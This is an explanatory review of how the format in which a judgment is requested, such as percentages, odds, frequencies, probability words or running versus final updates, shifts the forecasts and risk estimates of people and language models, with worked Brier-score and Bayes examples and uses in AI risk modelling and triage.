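# How elicitation format changes the forecasts and risk judgments of language models

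## Model forecasts and risk judgments, and how their quality is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. People can ask it questions in ordinary language, including some that call for a number, such as the chance that a law passes, the share of phishing attacks that succeed, or a danger score for a transcript. The number depends, as it should, on the question and the evidence, but it can also depend on the elicitation format, which is everything else about how someone asks for the judgment and extracts it from the model's output. For example, asking for a percentage and asking for odds are different formats.

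Psychologists have long known that people's judgments shift with the response mode, which is the kind of answer a question requires, such as a choice, a rating, a price or a probability. This matters in practice for language models because one program can produce thousands of judgments in the same format, and any distortion from that format affects all of them.

### Three uses in oversight

The simplest use of a model's probability is as a forecast of an event, which readers act on directly. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities from three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of experts and the forecasting community Metaculus, and gives the reasoning behind the AI forecasts.

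Risk models use probability estimates as inputs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks that criminals or states might carry out with AI help. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Human experts estimated how AI changes these quantities in one of the nine scenarios, and language models in the role of experts supplied estimates at scale. An attack succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so the step probabilities multiply. A hypothetical five-step attack would succeed 33% of the time if each step had an 80% chance of success, but 17% of the time if each had a 70% chance. An elicitation format that lowered every answer by ten percentage points would therefore cut the estimated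 risk roughly in half, even though no single answer would look odd.

The third use is triage. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, for example for safety, and its score can determine what a person reviews. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI watched its internal coding agents with a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and a severity level, and alerted staff to suspicious cases. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) proposed a deployment test for chatbots that support family caregivers. A chatbot passes with a score of 70% or more, needs a manual check if it scores from 50% to 70%, and fails if it scores lower, misses an explicit crisis or gives medical advice. If a judge's scores were five points higher on one answer scale than on another, a chatbot that scored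 67% on the lower-scoring scale would score 72% on the other and pass without a manual check.

### Accuracy against skilled human forecasters

The main benchmark for event forecasts is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and dataset questions, which software generates from databases of, for example, share prices or economic statistics. Nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are submitted, so a model cannot have memorised them. ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

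In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The paper projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Some months later, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the central estimate at November 2026.

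The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, earlier than expected, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large between equally accurate forecasters. The p-values for the other two companies were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case for parity is weaker for their systems.

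*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, challenged the comparison. The human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving, and a statistical adjustment must account for differences between the question sets. The institute concedes that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time. A tournament with live opponents avoids the problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot, but on ordinary questions about events it is fair to rate the best AI systems level with the best people.

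Whole forecasting systems achieved that standing. Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse the reasoning before producing a final forecast. A model given only the question does much worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no context. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes".

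Parity with human forecasters on ordinary questions does not extend to every judgment that oversight needs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that forecasting researchers think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. The cyber risk models consist largely of such questions, such as how likely a step of an attack is to succeed if an AI system can solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. Alexander adds that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, citing the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

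### How a model produces a number

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, its output layer assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

A language model can give two different probabilities for the same event. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will open by June and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The output layer might put 0.62 on "Yes", 0.31 on "No" and the remainder on other tokens. These are token probabilities, read directly from the model. An analyst would usually rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to one, which gives "Yes" 0.62/0.93, or 67%. If the model is instead asked for a percentage, it might write "75%". This is a stated probability, also called verbalized confidence, and it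 need not match the 67%. A second run may also produce "70%", since the output layer may have given only slightly more probability to "75" than to "70".

Written reasoning affects the forecast in the same way. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a paragraph of argument changes the probabilities used to choose the final number.

### Calibration, discrimination and their scores

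Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate events that happen from events that do not. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

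Ten invented forecasts show how to measure both. Five of the ten events happen.

| Forecast | Events | Happened | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.84 |

The Brier score is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the top row, three events do not happen and contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each, while the one that happens contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The three rows add up to 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

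Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures only the gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. The analyst groups similar forecasts into bins and averages the gaps across bins, weighting each by its number of forecasts. In this example, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.08. The result depends on the choice of bins. With all ten forecasts in one bin, the mean forecast is 54%, the observed frequency is 50%, and the ECE drops to 0.04, although no forecast has changed.

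Unlike ECE, the Brier score is proper, meaning that honest reporting is the forecaster's best strategy. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness (how concentrated the forecasts are).

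To see which of the two is at fault in a bad score, Li and colleagues use the Murphy decomposition:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequency in each group of forecasts is from the overall frequency, and it reflects discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on how balanced the outcomes are. For the ten forecasts, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.21, the same score as before.

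A change of format can improve calibration while worsening discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose the forecasts in the table came from an open scale, on which the model could write any percentage. The model then forecasts the same ten events on a scale with only two options, 40% ("unlikely") and 60% ("likely"). Two of the five events it marks unlikely happen, as do three of the five it marks likely.

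| | Open scale | Two-option scale |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Correctly ordered pairs | 74% | 60% |

The last row shows how often an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not, across all such pairs, with ties counted as half. The two-option scale has a perfect ECE, but the open scale is more useful to a reviewer with time for only four cases. Taking the four highest forecasts on the open scale would catch three of the five real events, while picking four of the five "likely" cases at random would catch 2.4 on average. The open scale's miscalibration is also easier to correct. Once outcomes show that events forecast at "90%" happen 75% of the time and those forecast at "20%" happen 25% of the time, anyone can relabel the forecasts, but relabelling cannot restore distinctions that the two-option scale never recorded.

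### Bayes' rule in log-odds

Frequencies test a collection of forecasts. Bayes' rule tests a single change of mind, by fixing how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because on that scale evidence adds:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

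Suppose an investigator puts the chance that an account belongs to an attacker at 20%. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and their natural logarithm is −1.39. The investigator then finds a log entry that an attacker would be six times as likely as an ordinary user to produce. The logarithm of 6 is 1.79, and adding the two logarithms gives 0.41, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 and a probability of 60%. Moving only to 45% would be under-updating, since it covers about two thirds of the required distance in log-odds, and moving to 80% would be over-updating. Because addition gives the same total in any order, pieces of evidence that are independent given whether the hypothesis is true should lead to the same final probability in any order. If the order changes the answer, the investigator has made an error, which can be detected without knowing whether the account belongs to an attacker.

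### Format choices, and when a different number is justified

Anyone who asks a model for a judgment has to make several choices, often without noticing. The answer can be a percentage, odds, a frequency such as "3 in 100", a word such as "unlikely", or a score from 1 to 10. The model can give a new estimate after each piece of evidence or one final estimate after all of it. It can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. The person asking also chooses whether to read the answer from one stated number, from several candidate numbers with a weight on each, or from token probabilities.

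Two formats can properly yield different forecasts if they give the model different information. Xu and colleagues write an event forecast as P(Z = 1 | I), the probability that event Z happens given I, the information available before the forecast. If a change of procedure alters I, the forecast should change too. The institute behind ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the current market price in the prompt. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found that adding the price improved 29 of 30 runs, with a median gain of 15.66 points on the Brier Index. This index rescales the Brier score so that 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The large gain comes from added information, but even with the price, the models scored lower than they would have by copying it.

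Extra computation can also justify a new estimate. A model that writes ten lines of arithmetic before answering has the same evidence as a model that answers immediately, but has done more reasoning from it. Whether the later estimate is better is an empirical question, and the Brier score is the right way to measure it.

A format bias is a difference between forecasts that comes from the elicitation format alone, with information and computation held equal. People show this bias when forecasting AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that framing alone can shift by 10 to 15 years people's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, even with its definition held fixed. In the simplest cases, arithmetic is enough to detect the bias. A chance of 20% and odds of 1 to 4 are the same probability, so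 a model that answers 20% when asked for a percentage and 1 to 9 when asked for odds has made at least one mistake, whether or not the event happens.

Such checks matter most where outcomes are scarce. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that there is little data on realised harm directly linked to AI, which makes risk models hard to validate. Researchers can't compute a Brier score for the probability of an attack that has never been tried, but they can still ask for that probability in two ways and compare the answers.

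## Percentages, odds, frequencies and words: how the answer scale moves a judgment

Psychologists first made such comparisons with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets like this one:

- the safe bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- the long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

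The safe bet is worth $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94, so there is almost no reason to prefer either on expected value. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they preferred to play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. Students rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the safe bet, and 83% never did.

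Carelessness is a poor explanation, because random slips would go both ways. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. They still chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 32% of cases, against 5% for the opposite pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had three times chosen a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points. He had priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports the same effect among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so experience with gambling does not remove it.

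They proposed that a person naming a price starts from the amount to win, here $16, and adjusts it downward for the poor odds, but not far enough. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. When students named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, their prices for long shots fell close to expected value and reversals became less common.

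### Compatibility and contingent weighting

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, explained these results by a general principle that information gets more weight when it matches the form of the answer. A price is in dollars, so the dollar payoffs of a bet count for more when people price bets than when they choose between them.

They tested the principle on forecasts too. They gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve large companies: its market value in 1986, in billions of dollars, and its rank by profit in 1987. Half the students predicted the company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Both groups were predicting market value from the same information, but the 1986 value carried 64% of the weight in the dollar forecasts and only 32% in the rank forecasts. As a result, the order of the companies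 changed. On average, the first group put Chevron ($21.3 billion) above Dow Chemical ($20.5 billion), while the second group put Dow (26th) above Chevron (30th).

Starting from the matching number and adjusting too little could explain only part of this result, because the effect also appeared in a similar experiment on course grades where students had no number to adjust. They only had to say which of two people would get the higher grade or the higher class rank. Those predicting grades picked the person with the better previous grade 56% of the time, compared with 49% for those predicting class rank, a small but statistically significant difference. If the principle holds for probabilities, a forecaster who has to answer in percent will lean too heavily on any percentages in the evidence.

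Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a 1988 paper, treat the weights themselves as contingent on the method of elicitation. For a simple bet with probability p of winning x dollars, one such model gives the bet a value of

log p + w · log x

where w is the weight on the payoff. The model allows w to be larger in pricing than in choice. Take a 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16, with no losses. The two bets have equal value when w is about 0.83. A person whose w is 0.7 when choosing and 1.0 when pricing will therefore choose the first bet and put a higher price on the second. Slovic and his co-authors report estimates of both weights for 179 people, and the pricing weight was larger for 87% of them.

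Compatibility does not account for everything. In a further experiment, 200 students evaluated pairs of bets in several ways, including by filling in a missing probability or a missing payoff that would make the two bets equally attractive. The share of answers that favoured the safer bet was:

| Method | Favoured the safer bet |
|---|---|
| Choosing between the bets | 76% |
| Filling in a missing probability | 73% |
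| Filling in a missing payoff | 49% |
| Pricing each bet | 37% |

Choice ranked above both fill-in tasks. If compatibility were the only influence, it should have ranked between them, because choice favours neither probabilities nor payoffs. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to a second effect, prominence, in which people give the attribute they consider most important more weight when choosing than when matching one option to another.

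Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data that contingent weighting could not fit. They proposed that people use a different rule to combine probabilities and payoffs in each task, rather than one rule with different weights. On either account, the method of asking helps produce the answer, so many psychologists hold that people construct many of their preferences and beliefs when asked, instead of looking up a stored value. On this view, there may be no "real" number for a better question to uncover, at least for unfamiliar topics.

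### Judging the risk of violence

Risk judgments also depend strongly on the answer scale. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, studied judgments of whether a person is "dangerous", which American judges can use as grounds for committing someone with a mental disorder to hospital. They wrote 32 short descriptions of patients that varied in eight features, such as past assaults, anger and delusions. For each patient, 191 young adults, mostly students, judged the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years, then said whether the patient was dangerous and whether they would use coercion if the patient refused treatment.

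About half the participants gave the probability on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with more options for small probabilities. It ran from "less than 1 chance in 1,000" through 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, then in steps of five points to 40%, and ended with "greater than 40%". In a second study, 137 forensic clinicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, judged eight of the cases on the same two scales.

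| | Students, 0–100% scale | Students, small-probability scale | Clinicians, 0–100% scale | Clinicians, small-probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean judged probability | 44% | 12% | 41% | 19% |
| Answers of 20% or more | 89% | 27% | 80% | 43% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 37% | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| Would use coercion | 49% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

The means for the second scale depend on the number assigned to the answer "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan counted it as 70%. Counting it as 100% would raise the clinicians' mean by less than three points, so this choice does not explain the gap.

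The ranking of the patients barely changed. Across cases, the mean probabilities on the two scales correlated at 0.95 among the students and 0.99 among the clinicians. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had used the options like points on a rating scale and paid little attention to the numbers. Consistent with this, the median probability at which students began to call a patient dangerous was 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, and both options lie about three fifths of the way up their lists.

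The students may have treated the scale as information to some extent. A list full of small probabilities suggests that the researcher expects small answers, perhaps because violence by patients is rare, and the students given that list also called fewer patients dangerous. The clinicians called a third of the patients dangerous on either scale, so it is unlikely that the scale changed their view of the patients. Instead, it changed what they meant by the numbers. Of the cases that clinicians put at exactly 20%, they called 2% dangerous on the first scale and 53% on the second.

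A probability from such a scale means little to someone who does not know the other options. For one patient, the clinicians' mean was 52% on the first scale and 27% on the second, a difference that should matter to a court. A rule to review every patient rated 20% or above would have applied to 80% of the clinicians' answers on one scale and 43% on the other. Any fixed cut-off on an AI system's risk estimate could have the same problem. Slovic and Monahan argued for estimates guided by statistics on how often similar patients had become violent, rather than a return to plain labels, even though the labels were more stable.

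Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, used summaries of real cases to test an earlier suggestion to ask for frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar patients would be violent. They sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association for psychiatry and law, and 409 replied. Scales with more options for small values still led to lower estimates, even when respondents gave frequencies or were taught how to make such judgments.

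Clinicians also gave lower estimates on frequency scales than on probability scales, but at any given level of likelihood, they judged a patient to pose a higher risk if the number was a frequency. Telling clinicians that a patient's risk was a certain number in 100 alarmed them much more than giving them the equivalent probability. The proposed explanation is that "20 out of 100 patients" brings to mind 20 violent people, whereas "20% likely" brings to mind very little.

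This explanation has had mixed support. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, tested whether other ways of making an outcome vivid would also make decisions more cautious. It found that frequencies and vivid descriptions both did, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Even so, the format in which someone reads a risk can affect their decision separately from the format in which someone else estimated it. An analyst who collects estimates as percentages and reports them as "so many in 100" may well change the reader's decision without changing any probability.

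### Estimates of human extinction

The scales in the violence studies went no lower than "less than 1 in 1,000". Rarer events allow a much wider range of answers, so format can have a larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute found an extreme case in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts of catastrophes from experts and superforecasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, compared with 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

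In a follow-up survey, the institute asked members of the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate by 2100 | Asked in percent | Asked for "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
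| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

These answers cannot both express a settled belief. But the survey does not show that odds caused the drop, because the format and the examples changed together. The examples may have caused most of it by making tiny probabilities seem normal, as the small options on the violence scale did. The format may also have lowered the answers by itself. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, people have to write 0.0000067%, but to fill in "1 in X" they only have to think of a large number. Separating the two causes would take at least two more groups, one that sees the examples and answers in percent, and one that fills in "1 in X" without seeing them.

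The result also doesn't show which answer is better. The lower answer came from respondents who were given examples to help with small numbers, but those examples could have pulled answers too low just as easily as the percent format could have pushed them too high.

For AI policy, it matters more whether the answer format shifts experts' estimates as much as the public's. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the clinicians in the violence study also had relevant experience, and the scale still halved their estimates. Even an effect much smaller than the public's would be serious. If a change of format lowered the experts' median for AI-caused extinction by a factor of ten, it would fall from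 3% to 0.3%. The follow-up survey covered only the public, so it can't show how much the format affects experts.

### Valuations and choices by language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could plausibly inherit some of these effects. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a test that resembles the comparison of prices and choices. They gave six models a description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In one type of question, the models had to state the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, they saw two items with prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

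A model's separate valuations of two options should agree with its direct comparison of them. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $500 for one that costs $360. The first flight leaves the traveller $100 better off and the second $140. When asked to compare the flights directly, the model should say that the second could cost $40 more before the two were equally good. If it says that the second would have to be $20 cheaper, it is ranking the first flight higher, which contradicts its valuations.

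Ford and colleagues made 48 such comparisons per model and asked each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreement from random variation. The two types of question disagreed by more than chance in 42% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B, the most consistent model on this test, compared with 83% for GPT-5.5, 85% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two questions clearly favoured different offers. The researchers also fitted a single set of values to all of each model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

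Both questions ask for dollars, so a mismatch of units cannot explain the disagreement. For models, judging one item alone seems to differ from comparing two, much as it does for people. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether models are less consistent than people. Repeating a question and averaging the answers reduces noise, but the average converges on a value that depends on the type of question.

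Another format choice is whether to allow a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with those that guide their choices in concrete dilemmas. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both ways for 24 models and measured how well the rankings agreed using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

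When models had to pick one of two options in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement between the two sets of answers varied widely. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. Agreement rose for many models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it went from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models.

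Dropping the neutral answers to abstract questions removes weak preferences from the ranking, which makes it more reliable. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers so often that too few decisions remained to support a ranking. These effects do not mean that the models' values became more and then less coherent. A reported gap between what a model says and what it does may therefore come as much from the permitted answers as from the model.

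Forcing a yes-or-no answer is especially risky with unlikely events. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models play up to 500 survey respondents, each with a given age, gender, region and level of education or social grade. In one condition, the model ticked every answer that applied to the respondent. In the other, it gave a probability for each answer. When ticking answers, two of five models did not report an emergency room visit for any simulated American, although 22% of real respondents reported one. Such a visit is unlikely for almost any individual, so a model that must choose leaves the box empty each time, and the total is zero even though the event is fairly common. A yes-or-no question about an unlikely hazard could hide the risk in the same way.

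Probabilities reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in the eight comparisons on surveys that matched the real population and set no limit on the number of answers. But a German survey allowed at most two answers, and two of the three models gave probabilities that looked reasonable one at a time but added up to 620% and 760%, as if each respondent had picked six or seven answers. These two models' errors were much larger than with ticked boxes until Doudkin scaled the probabilities down to fit the limit.

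These three studies show that models' answers depend on the form of the question. But none of them asked a model for the same probability in both percent and odds, so they don't show whether a model's estimate would drop as the public's did, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

### Probability words

Models often express risk in words such as "unlikely", and people read those words differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions, ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

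The models ordered the words as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37, though some people read it as close to zero and others as close to 50. People's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models' numbers were about five points higher per word. The gap may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence is weak.

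Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent but did not remove the upward shift. It also increased the differences between models. An explanation can therefore make a biased answer more repeatable, and a user who mistakes consistency for accuracy will trust it too much. Some smaller models did worse when asked to explain their answers. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a high probability, and GPT-OSS 20B once put "almost certain" at 1% after assessing how likely the prompt's wording was to appear in ordinary text.

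The prompt asked for the number first and the reason second, so the visible explanation came too late to affect the number, and this is not a clean test of reasoning before answering. The request for an explanation may have changed the answers, or hidden reasoning may have done so in the models that use it.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models use probability words consistently. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then, in a separate query, asked what number that word stands for. The average difference from the original number was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and more than 26 for each of four smaller models. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of 25, so converting a forecast into words and back would lose most of its information in those smaller models.

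*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models put numerical risks into words, and all nine tended to overstate the likelihood compared with the ranges that experts assign to the same phrases. The models received a set of 100 numerical risk estimates for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and had to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The earlier results might suggest the opposite, that models' words are falsely reassuring, because a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 20% will underestimate the risk if a model uses it for 25%. But those results show how models read such words, and models may not choose words in the same way.

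GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, with almost no overall tendency in either direction, while seven other models were off by 24 to 41 points. Most of those seven were small, and the two studies used different tasks and partly different words, so the direction of the bias in current large models remains uncertain. Giving the models the central estimate in advance did not improve their choice of words, so the difficulty seems to be in turning a number into a phrase rather than in working out the number.

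The models did worse when asked to describe how certain the estimate itself was. A 30% risk based on a lot of data should be described as more certain than a 30% risk based on very little, yet all nine models kept to a few middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread of the estimates. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the underlying numbers, with 1 as the best score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, or 0.57 with a different measure of spread. It gave the same certainty phrase whenever the input was the same.

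## Running updates and single final estimates in people

People can be asked for a new estimate after each piece of evidence or for a single estimate at the end. Psychologists call the first format "step-by-step" and the second "end-of-sequence". The same evidence should lead to the same number either way, but people often give different numbers, usually because the order of the evidence affects them. This effect is called recency when they give the latest evidence more weight than its content warrants, and primacy when they give the earliest evidence too much weight.

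### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an influential account of these effects in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). Their belief-adjustment model treats a belief as a number from 0 to 1. The current belief serves as an anchor, and each new piece of evidence leads to an adjustment:

new belief = current belief + w × (s − R)

Here *s* is the strength of the evidence as the person sees it, *R* is the reference point they compare it with, and *w* is the weight on the difference. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) gives the same general form for all models of this type.

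The reference point R depends on how the person reads the evidence. In evaluation mode, they judge whether it supports or contradicts the hypothesis. The strength s then runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0, so supporting evidence always raises the belief. In estimation mode, they read each item as pointing to a particular level. Here s runs from 0 to 1 and R is the current belief, so a report that suggests 60% raises the belief of someone at 50% and lowers that of someone at 70%.

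The weight depends on the current belief:

- if the evidence is below the reference point, w = α × current belief
- if it is above the reference point, w = β × (1 − current belief)

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a stronger belief loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information. Hogarth and Einhorn called this a contrast effect.

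For example, a person in evaluation mode might start at 0.5, have full sensitivity (α = β = 1), and receive one item of strength +0.6 and one of −0.6.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Positive first | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Negative first | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

Under Bayes' rule, evidence of equal and opposite strength cancels out in either order. An item with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a belief from 0.50 to 0.80, and an equally strong item against the hypothesis would return it to 0.50. In the model, the first item also raises the belief to 0.80, but the second lowers it to 0.32, which under Bayes' rule would require a ratio of 8.5 against the hypothesis. The second item counts for about twice as much because it arrives when the belief is high.

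The gap between the two orders is α × β × the strengths of the two items, ignoring signs, whatever the starting belief. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For someone half as sensitive to both kinds of evidence, it would be only 0.09. If all the evidence is positive, order makes no difference in evaluation mode, because each item closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1, and the combined effect is the same in any order. In estimation mode, order can still matter. Starting from 0.5 with full sensitivity, a report that suggests 0.9 followed by one that suggests 0.6 leads to 0.63, while the reverse order leads to 0.71.

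In the model, a person making a single final estimate combines all the evidence into one evaluation and adjusts once. In the example, +0.6 and −0.6 average to zero, so the belief stays at 0.5. There is no intermediate belief for the second item to contrast with. But the first item can still have too much influence if the person uses it as the anchor and averages the rest.

The model takes the strength of each item as given, but people may also consider why they are seeing it. Barnett and his co-authors studied a contest in which a speaker tried to convince people that a set of five sticks was long by revealing one of them. A stick only slightly longer than the five-inch midpoint lowered people's belief that the set was long, but only among those who expected the speaker to reveal the strongest evidence available. This was reasonable, since a speaker with a longer stick would have shown it.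 The simplest anchor-and-adjust model, with its reference point at zero, fitted these answers much worse than a model of listeners who reason about the speaker's motives. An update in the seemingly wrong direction is therefore not always an error, and a fair test of order effects must use an order that carries no information.

### Predictions and tests with auditors and investors

When some evidence supports the hypothesis and some opposes it, Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions depend on the length and complexity of the series of evidence as well as on the response mode.

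| Series of mixed evidence | Running updates | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Primacy | Primacy |

A short series has up to about 12 items and a long one 17 or more. A task is complex if each item contains a lot of information or the material is unfamiliar. Combining many complex items at the end strains memory, so in the model people update as they go even if nobody asks them to. In a long series, their attention fades and later items change their estimates less, which favours primacy.

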